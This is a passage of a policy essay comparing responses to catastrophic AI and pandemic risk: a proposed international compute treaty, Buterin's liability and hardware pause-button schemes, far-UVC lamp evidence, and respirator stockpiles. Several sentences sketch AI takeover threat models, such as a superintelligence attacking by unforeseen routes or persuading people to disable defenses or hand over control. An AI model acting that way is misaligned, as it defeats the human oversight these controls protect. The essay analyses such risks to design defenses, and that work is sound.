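Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also from MIRI, make that point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) without assuming that every defense fails. They expect AI to speed up the development of some technologies that are cheap to use for attack and infeasible to defend against, and suggest that biological weapons may be one. Defenders might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but they think AI capable of attacking those systems will probably arrive first. Superintelligence could also bring new weapons, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. They consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one of these technologies will be both catastrophic and too difficult to stop.

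If there are $n$ such technologies and each independently has a probability $p$ of being catastrophic and undefendable, the chance of at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With ten technologies and a 10% chance for each, $P$ is about 65%. With thirty, it is about 96%. With ten technologies at 2% each, it is only about 18%. The conclusion depends on the number of technologies and the chance for each, which nobody knows, though $p$ need not be large for $P$ to be alarming. Good defenses still reduce the total risk by lowering $p$ for the threats they cover.

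### What a halt would require

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training any new model with more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need approval and monitoring. Existing models could stay in use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, so the treaty would prohibit another training run of that size. Any collection of chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

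The treaty would also ban some AI research, which Scher and colleagues regret but think is unavoidable. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 would fit under the $10^{24}$ limit after about 15 months. A single invention can also outpace this trend. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

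Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for clearer signs of danger, because developers cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments must also control how people run it. Waiting would also give chips time to spread, and states might build secret facilities.

Forethought objects to restraint as a strategy because slowing a technology down sets advocates of restraint against people who want it, and because another developer may step in if one stops. Anyone can start building helpful tools without first getting others to agree. Estimates from Scher and colleagues support the second objection. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of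 years. They therefore want worldwide enforcement, starting with diplomacy and sanctions, but acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist today.

### Short timelines and the pause button

In *d/acc*, Buterin admits that his 2023 essay offered no specific way to slow dangerous AI. The critique he found most compelling came from the AI safety community. According to this critique, people could build all the defenses he recommends if strong AI were half a century away. But if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence comes three years after that, accelerating good technology is not enough. On this view, governments must also slow harmful technology, with rules that may upset powerful people.

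Buterin responds by considering which rules he would support if AI were very risky and superintelligence were perhaps five years away. He worries that rules written for today's technology will soon be out of date. For example, SB-1047, a 2024 California bill, mainly targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train, and DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thinks armed forces are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and expects governments to exempt them from safety rules.

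Buterin's first choice is legal liability, which lets victims sue for damage. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does and their fear of lawsuits would push developers toward tools that follow instructions closely. Some users are anonymous or too poor to pay, so he would also consider liability for companies that build AI or offer it as a service. Another of his suggestions is to hold owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe. Companies would then have a financial reason to secure their servers and biology laboratories against attack. In effect, private owners would pay for some of the defenses that grants now fund. But courts act after the damage, and he concedes that liability does not reach militaries and others above the law.

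If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. He expects people to use such a period well, arguing that a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a century of complacency. Governments could prepare by requiring owners to register large AI machines and verify their locations. He also proposes a more advanced version that works through the hardware itself:

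1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in every new industrial-scale AI machine, but not in consumer computers.
2. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, publish their digital signatures.
3. The trusted chip checks the signatures and lets the machine keep running only if all three are present.
4. In an emergency, the bodies withhold their signatures and the machines stop.

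Because the signatures are not tied to any particular machine, nobody can approve one machine without approving all of them. Buterin hopes this would prevent governments from exempting their own militaries, and that the need to go online every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to home computers. He argues that the button would place little burden on developers until someone used it.

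If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a 90% cut in computing power would leave developers with the equivalent of 30% of their original computing power after one year and 90% after two. A 99% cut would leave 3% and then 9%. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during the pause, because researchers need chips for experiments, so developers would recover more slowly than these figures imply. Even so, the difference between a 90% and a 99% cut appears to matter a great deal over two years.

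Scher and colleagues think owners could probably get around technical controls if inspectors do not know where the chips are, for instance by refusing to update the software that runs them. They therefore want inspectors to have physical access at first. Buterin proposes random inspections, but his trusted chip would go into newly produced machines, so existing machines would need another solution. Unlike a limit on training, his button would also stop people from running a dangerous model that already exists.

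The pause button would stop defenders' models too. If a dangerous AI were attacking networks, hospitals and companies that relied on AI to detect intrusions would have to compete for the remaining 1 to 10% of computing power. Filters, physical login keys and encryption would keep working, which is a further reason to want defenses that do not depend on AI.

The cryptocurrency news site Coinlive reported that a critic called the proposal naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it was daunting, but replied that it would be easier than other pauses because the hardware enforces it and the main decisions come before the dangerous period. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on AI data centers in December 2025, Buterin again argued for an emergency button over an immediate slowdown (Stocktwits, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI*, 2025).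 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later announced a bill for the moratorium (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

Buterin calls both liability and the pause button stopgaps. He expects a laptop to be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. He thinks the extra time is useful only if people use it to build defenses against hacking, engineered disease and manipulation.

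### Where the three positions part

Unlike AI detectors, filters and encryption do not have to keep pace with the attacker's AI. A treaty keeps working only if governments comply with it and lower its training limits whenever algorithms improve. The case for AI-free defense is therefore strongest for the threats that such defense covers, though Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence will attack in some other way.

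AI-driven defense and restraint can both give people power to misuse, in a way that making respirators does not. A model that designs treatments may also help someone design a weapon, and OpenAI relies on vetting to prevent this. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt admit that coordination tools could help a small clique gain and hold power. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has a similar problem, because it lets governments track chips and researchers. They accept this risk because they think the alternative, perhaps one to ten people controlling a superintelligence, is worse. Buterin's chip would give each of three signing bodies a veto over the world's industrial AI, which any of them could use as leverage.

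Some defenses can be in place sooner than others. Software can reach defenders within days of its release, but lamps and masks take longer because factories have to make them. A treaty requires rivals to agree, which Scher and colleagues hope to achieve in stages. One reader discussing *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong doubted that governments would invest heavily in defenses before a disaster, since even Covid had not led them to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. The same doubt applies to a treaty and to a pause button, which manufacturers would have to install years before anyone needed it.

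Each approach leaves some threats unaddressed. Lamps, masks and secure code do not stop an AI from persuading people to switch them off or hand over control. AI-driven defense offers no protection if the defenders' own models turn out to be untrustworthy. A halt would not prevent natural pandemics, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would leave existing models in use. Mythos Preview has since shown how well a model can write exploits, so if a halt began now, hospitals would still have to defend themselves against attackers with models of that strength.

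## Far-UVC light against airborne pathogens

Buterin estimated how far a society could slow an engineered disease, and cleaner air made the largest contribution, a fourfold cut in transmission. Far-UVC lamps, one way to clean the air, shine across a whole room while people are using it and inactivate microbes on the way from one person to another. Scientists have measured this effect many times, in small boxes and in full-sized rooms, but no randomized trial has yet shown that people who live or work under the lamps catch fewer infections.

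### How the light works

Conventional germicidal lamps emit 254-nanometer ultraviolet light, which disables microbes effectively because their genetic material absorbs it strongly. The light also harms living cells in human skin and eyes, so installers often point the lamps into the space above people's heads and rely on air currents to carry microbes up into the beam. This method, called upper-room ultraviolet, dates from the 1940s.

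Proteins strongly absorb 222-nanometer light. The outermost layer of human skin consists of dead cells packed with protein, so very little of the light reaches the living cells beneath. The eye has no dead layer, but its tears and outermost cells absorb most of the light. A virus is only about a tenth of a micrometer across, while a human cell is usually ten or more, so the light passes all the way through the virus.

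Researchers are less sure what happens inside the virus. In experiments on an RNA virus, light near 220 nanometers did far more damage than the RNA's own absorption of that light would explain. One proposed explanation is that the virus's proteins absorb the light and pass its energy to the RNA next to them. Another is that proteins damaged by the light bond to the RNA or break it.

The lamps contain krypton and chlorine. Besides 222-nanometer light, they emit a little light at longer wavelengths, which penetrates deeper into the body. Manufacturers can block the longer wavelengths with a filter, and the safety evidence for far-UVC applies to lamps that have one.

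### How much light is safe

Safety bodies limit the dose, the energy that falls on each square centimeter of the body over a working day. The international limit at 222 nanometers is 23 millijoules per square centimeter (mJ/cm²). The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, whose limits US employers commonly follow, allows 160 mJ/cm² for the eyes and 478 for the skin over eight hours, according to *The impact of far-UVC on pathogen reduction in healthcare facility built environments* (Anderson, Lott and colleagues, 2026). These limits are about 7 times the international one for eyes and 21 times for skin.

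The American figure was also 23 until it rose during a Canadian care-home trial. The trial's protocol, *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024), describes how the team replaced its lamps with stronger ones in response.

Spread evenly over eight hours, the international limit corresponds to an intensity of 0.0008 milliwatts per square centimeter (mW/cm²), and the US eye limit to 0.0056. People rarely stand still in the brightest spot, so an installer can exceed these intensities in parts of a room and still keep everyone under the limits.

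Researchers know more about the safety of far-UVC below current exposure limits than above them. Görlitz, Justen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies*, conclude that the evidence so far supports using the lamps within existing guidelines. They call for long, high-dose trials to find where harm begins, because people may want stronger light in the acute phase of a pandemic. The evidence on skin is fairly robust and the evidence on eyes much sparser, according to *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If so, eye safety will probably limit how bright the lamps can be.

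Far-UVC also splits some of the oxygen in the air, which produces ozone. Ozone irritates the lungs and reacts with vapors from products such as cleaners and furniture to form fine particles that people inhale. Specialists disagree about how much this matters. The forum post calls the effect on indoor air chemistry substantial. Slides hosted on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, about a Columbia University test room, describe changes in air quality as significant only when lamps run above the regulatory limits in very airtight rooms.

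Part of the disagreement is about ventilation. Brighter light makes more ozone, and fresh air carries it away. Poorly ventilated rooms benefit most from the lamps but also build up the most ozone. Using stronger light in an emergency would add ozone to every room, regardless of how much light people's eyes can tolerate.

### From light to air changes

Engineers compare air-cleaning devices by their equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), the rate of ventilation with clean air that would remove infectious particles as fast as the device does. For far-UVC, they calculate eACH from the microbe's susceptibility $k$, in cm²/mJ, which measures how readily a given dose inactivates it, and the average light intensity $E$ in the room, in mW/cm².

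Each second, the light inactivates a fraction $kE$ of the microbes that are still infectious. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so

$$\text{eACH} = 3600\,k\,E.$$

Ventilation also removes a fixed fraction of the particles per unit of time, so the two rates add up. If an infectious person keeps releasing microbes into a room with $\lambda$ ordinary air changes per hour, their concentration settles at a level inversely proportional to the total removal rate. Switching on the lamps therefore leaves this share of the original concentration:

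$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \text{eACH}}.$$

For a microbe with $k = 4$ and an average intensity of 0.001 mW/cm², the lamps provide $3600 \times 4 \times 0.001 = 14.4$ equivalent air changes per hour. In a room with 2 ordinary air changes per hour, the concentration falls to $2/16.4$, or about 12%, of its level without the lamps. Fans alone would need to supply more than eight times the present ventilation to get the same result, with correspondingly higher heating and cooling bills. Eight hours at that average intensity would expose a person to 28.8 mJ/cm², which is slightly over the international limit and far below the American one.

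Susceptibility to far-UVC varies considerably between microbes. Columbia researchers measured it for three airborne viruses in a small laboratory chamber. The last two columns of the table use their values with the same intensity and the same 2 ordinary air changes.

| Virus | $k$ (cm²/mJ) | Dose that inactivates 90% (mJ/cm²) | eACH at 0.001 mW/cm² | Concentration left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse norovirus | 2.4 | 0.98 | 8.5 | 19% |
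| Human coronavirus OC43 | 12.4 | 0.19 | 45 | 4% |
| Influenza A (H1N1) | 20.1 | 0.11 | 72 | 3% |

The value for influenza is uncertain by about 40% in either direction. The formula also assumes that air mixes thoroughly, so every particle receives the average dose. In a real room, some air lingers in corners and some goes straight from the inlet to the exhaust. *Large-Scale Chamber Tests of In-Room Germicidal Ultraviolet (GUV) Systems* (Blatchley, Belenky, Claus et al., 2026) points out that no uniform standard exists for testing lamps in large chambers or for applying the results to other rooms.

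### Tests in rooms

The most controlled evidence comes from a room-sized chamber in Leeds. Physics World's *Far-UVC light zaps airborne pathogens in realistic conditions* reports that researchers ventilated the chamber at about three air changes per hour, as in a typical home or office, and continuously released the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* until its level in the air was stable. They sampled the air for an hour, then switched on the ceiling lamps and sampled for another hour while still releasing bacteria. The lamps cut airborne bacteria by more than 92% when kept within the international exposure limit and by more than 98% within the US limit, equivalent to about 35 and 184 air changes per hour, respectively.

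These results are better than the formula predicts. With the value of $k$ from small laboratory chambers, 184 equivalent air changes would require an average intensity of about 0.042 mW/cm². The brightest setting in the Leeds work was 0.0027 mW/cm², about a fifteenth of that.

The gap was much wider in a test that Columbia researchers published in 2024. They ran it in a room of the university's animal facility, where staff release mouse norovirus into the air when they empty soiled bedding from the cages. The virus is common in laboratory mice and harmless to people. The researchers put four far-UVC lamps on the ceiling and ran them on alternate weeks for four months while the staff worked as usual. They sampled the air and tested whether the virus in it could still infect cells. With the lamps on, infectious airborne virus fell by 99.8% (95% confidence interval 98.2% to 99.9%).

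The reduction is large but difficult to convert into air changes. The room had 36 ordinary air changes per hour, and the simple calculation gives an implausible 14,800 equivalent air changes from the lamps. The researchers argued that the air was poorly mixed, especially near the sampler, and that a common correction brings the figure down to 1,480. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) note in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* that the average intensity in that room was only 0.00082 mW/cm². At that intensity, and with the laboratory value of $k$, the formula gives about 7 equivalent air changes, roughly 1/200 of the corrected figure.

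The Columbia team suggested that tests in small chambers, where air flows smoothly, underestimate how vulnerable particles are when they tumble through a real room. The sampler may also have been in slow-moving air that received more light than the average. The first explanation would mean that far-UVC works better than its formula predicts, while under the second, this result would be a poor predictor of performance in other rooms. The study rests on 20 air samples, 12 with the lamps on and 8 with them off, and cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The team also found no change in ozone, which is unsurprising with 36 air changes an hour.

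Results from healthcare settings are less consistent. Anderson and colleagues found 14 studies that measured microbes on surfaces or in the air of healthcare buildings. Twelve looked only at the minutes or hours after exposures of at most 18 hours. The other two followed rooms over days or weeks. Researchers disclosed a conflict of interest in ten of the 14 studies, and lamp manufacturers paid for four.

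Only four of the studies tested air. In one, researchers filled a bathroom with a harmless virus, and about a ten-millionth of it remained after 45 minutes of far-UVC. In an Australian clinical room, the lamps added only 1.4 equivalent air changes, which was not statistically distinguishable from no treatment, and a portable filter did slightly better. Another team alternated weeks with and without far-UVC in a bathroom for 74 days and found no significant difference in the air or on surfaces.

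The Australian and Columbia figures differ by a factor of about a thousand. Differences in lamp strength, airflow and microbe must explain some of that gap, but many of the studies in the review reported the dose too poorly for readers to work out how much. In six of the 14 studies, sensors switched the lamps off when somebody came into the light. That may suit disinfecting surfaces, but it gives up the main advantage of far-UVC, which is that it can clean the air while an infectious person is breathing into it. Anderson and colleagues judge the evidence tentatively favorable but not enough to show that the lamps work in real healthcare buildings.

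### Infections in care homes

Fewer microbes in the air ought to mean fewer infections. Researchers have mostly looked for this effect in care homes, where respiratory outbreaks are frequent and deadly and many residents cannot keep a mask on or stay apart from others.

Anderson and colleagues mention a randomized trial that counted hospital-acquired infections, but both of its groups received far-UVC, so nobody can tell from it whether the lamps helped. Kristensen and colleagues, who knew of no earlier study of far-UVC and infection rates among care-home residents, ran a trial in Danish care homes in the winter of 2024–25. Ten homes had no far-UVC lamps, one had them in its common rooms, and one had them in both common rooms and bedrooms. The researchers counted infections that led to hospital treatment. After adjustment for age, the rate in the home with lamps only in common rooms was 88%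 lower than in the ten homes without lamps. In the home that also had lamps in bedrooms, it was 31% lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A real effect should not shrink when residents get more treatment. Each lamp group had only one home, and the homes were not randomized, so anything unusual about the first home could have produced its low rate. For example, it cleaned its common rooms daily, while most of the comparison homes did so less often. The count also included urinary infections, which often come from a resident's own bacteria and which no lamp could prevent. At least one author is affiliated with UV Medico, the company that makes the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern points to bias or chance and call the results preliminary until a randomized trial confirms them.

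The PRiVII trial could have provided that confirmation. Nix and colleagues randomized groups of 18 to 36 residents in Nova Scotia care homes to far-UVC lamps or to identical-looking lamps that gave only visible light. Neither staff nor residents knew which type they had. The trial aimed to enroll 550 people and finished on May 1, 2025, according to the copy of its registry entry on Syfrah, a clinical trial tracker. That entry, last updated in January 2026, lists no results, and none appear to have come out since.

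If PRiVII finds no significant effect, a moderate benefit will still be possible. After the trial's first year, Nix and colleagues calculated that detecting a 30% reduction would take between 470 and 968 participants. The true requirement is higher because people who live together tend to fall ill together, which the calculation did not take into account.

*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of conventional ultraviolet light in four care homes in South Australia. The researchers fitted appliances in shared areas, some relying on natural air movement and others using a fan to draw air past the lamp. They divided each home into two zones and alternated each zone between six weeks with the appliances on and six weeks with them off, over 110 weeks. Zones averaged 3.81 respiratory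 infections per six-week cycle with the appliances on and 4.17 with them off, a 9% difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a later analysis, Shoubridge and colleagues pooled the infections into a running total and modeled its weekly growth. They estimated 2.29 infections a week with the appliances on and 2.61 with them off, a statistically significant reduction of about 12%. *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (Shoubridge and Rogers, 2026) presents the trial as showing a significant reduction. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial had run much longer than planned, and it uses the same infections as the primary analysis. Both analyses found an effect of similar size, so they differ mostly in how confident we can be that the effect is real.

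Michael Klompas, a Harvard medical researcher, concluded in a commentary reported by Facilities Dive that air-cleaning technologies have so far shown limited impact on infections. More evidence on conventional ultraviolet should come from a blinded French trial with 848 devices in 12 nursing homes, described in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026). The trial, whose second and final winter ended in April 2026, can reliably detect only a halving of infections, so it too could miss an effect as small as the Australian one.

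A larger trial, run in Britain from 2021 to 2024, compared 48 care homes that received portable air filters with 47 that did not, with more than 1,100 residents between them. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports that the filters did not reduce winter respiratory infections, antibiotic use or staff absence. The devices used HEPA filters, which should let through fewer than one in a thousand tiny particles (Hunter and Brainard, 2026, *Air filters don't stop you catching infectious respiratory diseases, landmark study indicates*).

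The researchers did not measure air quality, so nobody knows how much cleaner the air in those homes became. Alastair Hay, who led the trial, told the University of Bristol that such measurements would have helped in designing future studies but would not change the main finding. He is right for a care-home manager who wants to know whether buying the devices helps, but pandemic planners also need to know whether clean air failed to protect people or the air never got clean.

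### Why clean common rooms may not be enough

Lamps in a dining room do nothing about infections that happen elsewhere. Suppose a share $s$ of infections comes from the air of the treated rooms, and the lamps leave a fraction $r$ of the microbes in that air. If infections fall in proportion to the microbes, the overall reduction is

$$s(1 - r).$$

If $r$ is 12%, as in the worked example, and a tenth of infections come from common-room air, the lamps would prevent about 9% of infections. Perfectly clean air in the common rooms would prevent only 10%. The Australian trial found a 9% difference, but nobody measured $s$ or $r$ there, so the match shows only that a small effect is compatible with lamps that work.

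In a care home, $s$ could plausibly be low. Nix and colleagues estimate that residents spend three to four hours a day in the common areas. Staff wash, dress and feed them at close range, where breath passes from one person to another in seconds. At 14.4 equivalent air changes an hour, a microbe remains infectious for about four minutes on average, so the light has little time to act on that breath. In the Australian trial, staff and residents could also move freely between treated and untreated zones.

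Repeated exposure can weaken the effect further. In the standard model of airborne infection, a person who inhales an average of $q$ infectious doses has a probability $1 - e^{-q}$ of catching the disease. If $q$ is 0.1, cutting it to 12% of that value lowers the risk from 9.5% to 1.2%. But if $q$ is 5, because a resident has eaten beside an infectious neighbor for a week, the same cut lowers the risk only from 99% to 45%. Some people the lamps protect in December will also catch the same virus later in the winter.

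Ultraviolet light can do much better when air is the only route of transmission. Cornille and colleagues cite an experiment in which conventional ultraviolet completely blocked airborne transmission of SARS-CoV-2 between animals. People in offices, classrooms and trains are perhaps closer to that situation than care-home residents, because they share air for hours and touch each other less. However, Kristensen and colleagues discuss a systematic review of air-treatment trials in private homes, a hospital ward and an office building, which found no clear evidence of fewer respiratory infections. None of those trials used far-UVC.

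Buterin's estimate of a fourfold cut in transmission means preventing 75% of infections. By the same calculation, if lamps leave 12% of the microbes in the air, $s$, the share of transmission that happens through treated room air, would have to be at least 85%. That might hold for a disease that spreads mainly through shared air, if lamps or filters were in homes as well as public buildings. Lamps in public buildings alone would fall well short, because families infect each other at home.

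### Against an engineered pathogen

Like a filter, a far-UVC lamp works without the pathogen being identified, so it would work on a new one from the first day. The light damages proteins and genetic material, which every virus has, and no virus can develop a protective layer like the dead outer layer of human skin. The value of $k$ can differ from one pathogen to another.

Published differences in susceptibility among natural microbes give some idea of how much margin defenders need. In the Columbia measurements, influenza was about eight times as susceptible as mouse norovirus, which lacks the fatty outer envelope that influenza and coronaviruses have. The susceptibility of bacteria varies by species and by where they are. Anderson and colleagues cite tests on silicone rubber in which some species needed at least twice the dose that others did. An installer who planned for influenza and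 then faced a virus as tough as mouse norovirus would get 8.5 equivalent air changes instead of 72. In the room with 2 ordinary air changes, the lamps would still remove about four-fifths of the virus.

To restore the original 72, the lamps would have to be about 8.5 times brighter. The American eye limit allows seven times the exposure of the international limit, which would recover most of the loss. Whether the defense has enough margin therefore depends partly on which limit is right for eyes and on whether the ventilation can handle the extra ozone. The trials that Görlitz and colleagues want would be useful for pandemic planning even if nobody ran the lamps at high doses in normal times.

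No experiment can show that an unknown pathogen will fall inside the natural range. As with respirators, a pathogen that infects people at a lower dose would call for a larger margin, even if $k$ stayed the same. The lamps also do little against diseases that do not spread through the air. For these reasons it would be unwise to rely on far-UVC alone, but it combines well with filtration, which captures particles by their physical properties and so has no equivalent of $k$. In a room with 2 ordinary air changes, filters that add 6 more would cut the concentration to a quarter of its original level even if the light did nothing. With the lamps on as well, the concentration of a virus as resistant to the light as mouse norovirus would fall to about 12%.

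## Stockpiled respirators

A respirator filters air at the wearer's nose and mouth, so it protects a nurse leaning over a patient, where lamps and ventilation have too little time to act. The physics of filtration is well established and dependable. Most problems come from the seal at the edge of the mask, the people who have to wear it, and storage in warehouses.

### Filters and face seals

A respirator filter is a mat of fine fibers that catch particles on contact, though the gaps between them are much wider than a virus. Large particles are too heavy to follow the air as it bends around a fiber, so they hit it and stick. Collisions with air molecules knock the smallest particles into fibers. Particles in between, a few tenths of a micrometer across or somewhat smaller, slip through most easily, so manufacturers give the fibers an electric charge that attracts them. The US certification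 test uses salt particles close to that size, and an N95, the standard disposable respirator, has to stop at least 95% of them. Whether the filter catches a particle depends on the particle's size, weight and charge, not on the genes of the virus inside.

The weak point is the seal. Breathing in lowers the pressure inside the mask, and air takes the easiest way in, which may be a gap beside the nose or under the chin. If a share $L$ of the inhaled air leaks in this way, and the filter lets through a share $p$ of the particles that reach it, the wearer inhales this fraction of the particles outside:

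$$I = L + (1-L)\,p$$

The protection factor is $1/I$. If the filter lets through 1% of the particles people exhale and 5% of the air leaks around the edge, the wearer inhales about 6% of the particles, a protection factor of 17. A perfect filter with the same leak would raise that only to 20. Cutting the leak to 1% with the original filter would raise it to 50.

Elastomeric respirators, which are reusable and have a rubber-like facepiece, usually seal better than disposable ones such as N95s. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) reports on a meeting where an expert compared the two types in several modeled pandemics. Elastomerics protected better because less air leaked around the sides, and the filters themselves made little difference. A well-fitted N95 was good enough in most scenarios, except for people who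 shared a workspace for long periods. These results come from models, and nobody at the meeting presented a trial that counted infections.

Powered respirators use a battery-driven fan to blow filtered air into a hood or mask. The extra pressure pushes air outward through any gaps, and a loose hood works for people whose beards or headwear would break a mask's seal. Powered respirators are expensive and can be loud.

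### What an assigned protection factor means

Employers choose respirators by their assigned protection factor. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets one for each class of device. A factor of 10 means that nearly all wearers should inhale at most a tenth of the particles in the surrounding air, provided the employer runs a proper programme of medical checks, fit tests and training. To pass the fit test for a half-mask, a wearer must reach a factor of 100, which leaves a margin for masks shifting during real work.

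OSHA gives disposable N95s and elastomeric half-masks the same protection factor of 10. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the elastomeric's at 100 to more than 1,000. OSHA's number is a minimum for a whole class of respirators, while the essay's numbers are closer to what a good device can do when it fits well. A planner who expects to hand out masks to untrained people should probably count on a number closer to OSHA's.

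The table compares the two. The prices and daily costs are from the essay, and the shelf lives are from *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo.

| Device | OSHA factor | Essay's estimate | Price | Cost per person per day over six months | Reuse and shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable N95 | 10 | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 | $0.25–$0.50 | About a shift; 5 years in storage |
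| Elastomeric half-mask | 10 | 100–1,000 or more | $20–$80 | $0.10–$0.50 | Thousands of shifts; often 10 years for the facepiece, 5 for filters |
| Powered respirator | 25–1,000, depending on type | About 10,000 | $600–$2,500 | $5–$15 | Reusable, with batteries to maintain |

The essay's daily cost for N95s is half the price of a mask, so it assumes that each one lasts two days. The Federation thinks even one full day is optimistic, because long wear and reuse often loosen the seal. Walker and colleagues cite yearly pandemic costs per person of $62.50 to $392.50 for N95s and $30 to $180 for an elastomeric respirator. Those ranges overlap, so a hospital that uses few N95s might save nothing by switching. The case for reusables is stronger in storage, because the Federation estimates that they take up 1.5% of the space of the equivalent supply of N95s.

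Older elastomeric respirators let the wearer's breath out through an unfiltered valve, so an infected wearer could still infect other people. Some newer models also filter exhaled air.

### What a factor of ten buys

In the earlier infection model, an inhaled dose $q$ carries a risk of $1 - e^{-q}$. In a very dangerous workplace, a worker without a mask might have a 30% risk of infection per shift, which corresponds to $q = 0.357$. A respirator with a protection factor of 10 cuts the dose to 0.0357 and the risk to 3.5%.

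If she takes the mask off for a tenth of the shift, to eat or to make herself understood, she is exposed at the full rate for that tenth and at a tenth of that rate for the rest. Her total is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$ of the unprotected dose. Her risk is 6.6%, nearly double what it would be if she kept the mask on.

With a better mask, the same lapse does far more damage in proportion:

| Protection factor | Risk per shift, mask always on | Risk per shift, off for a tenth | Risk over 100 shifts, always on | Risk over 100 shifts, off for a tenth |
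|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.36% | 3.8% | 30% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 97% |

A mask that is off for a tenth of the exposure cannot give an overall protection factor above 10, however good it is. The calculation assumes that the air is equally dangerous all day and that the danger lasts for 100 shifts, which is harsher than most outbreaks. Still, this limit makes an expensive respirator a poor purchase for a workplace where people take their masks off in a crowded lunchroom.

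Clean air helps most in those minutes. If far-UVC lamps in the lunchroom left 12% of the microbes, as in the earlier worked example, the worker with a protection factor of 100 would face a risk of about 0.75% per shift instead of 3.8%.

### How many to buy

Estimates of how large a stockpile should be differ by a factor of nearly 300, mostly because they cover different groups of people. Walker and colleagues recommend that the US government start with 200,000 reusable respirators, which would cost about $10 million, or $50 each. These would cover a large portion of the frontline hospital workers most at risk in the first months of a severe outbreak. The recommendation comes from a meeting the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held in April 2024. Snyder-Beattie's organization, Open Philanthropy, helped fund the project, according to the center's *Increasing Respiratory Protection for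 the Next Pandemic*.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping at least one reusable respirator at the workplace for every critical-infrastructure worker in the United States, a group it counts at about 50 million. Federal agencies would make these stockpiles a condition of emergency-preparedness grants, and OSHA would require them of employers who receive no such grants. Firms could instead pay a distributor to store the respirators or buy an option on a manufacturer's future output. The Federation acknowledges that an option leaves workers exposed until the respirators are delivered, when transport and warehouses may also be short of staff.

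Blueprint Biosecurity's *Towards a Theory of Pandemic-Proof PPE* (2024), written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, examines what equipment would protect vital workers against a feasible worst-case pathogen. According to Walker and colleagues, Gryphon recommends stockpiling enough to protect the essential workforce for 150 days, which comes to 58 million units, including an allowance for loss and damage. Government stockpiles would be 90% elastomeric respirators and 10% powered respirators, the latter for workers who can't wear elastomerics.

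A narrower definition of who is vital gives a smaller number. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues study the first three months of a pandemic much worse than Covid in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*. The lead author works at ALLFED, which plans for food supply after global disasters. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times, drawing each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range, to show the spread of results.

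| Quantity in the simulation | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| US vital workers | 27 million | 14–48 million |
| Reusable respirators they would need | 33 million | 16–65 million |
| Units in national stockpiles | 440,000 | 210,000–670,000 |
| Units in hospital, military and national stockpiles together | 1.5 million | 0.86–2.7 million |
| All units that could reach workers quickly | 7.1 million | 4.2–12 million |

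The whole accessible supply would meet about a fifth of the need. Most of it is in private workplaces such as factories, and nobody has a plan for moving it to power stations and food plants. In the simulation, however, making more protective equipment would require only about 270,000 units to protect the factory workers, postal workers, and the energy and telephone workers who support them. National stockpiles could probably cover that.

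The inputs are rough. For hospital stocks, Mulhall and colleagues relied on a 2015 survey in which 6% of facilities reported storing elastomerics and about half of the respondents weren't sure or didn't answer. The simulation also doesn't estimate how many workers would stay on the job, for which there are only precedents. Meat processing in the United States fell by as much as 40% at the worst point of Covid, and a third of water utilities had staff shortages. In Liberia, rice yields dropped by 12% during the 2014–16 Ebola outbreak, largely because people feared infection. Mulhall and colleagues worry most about control rooms, where a single case can send a whole shift of specialized operators into quarantine.

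### The bill for 50 million workers

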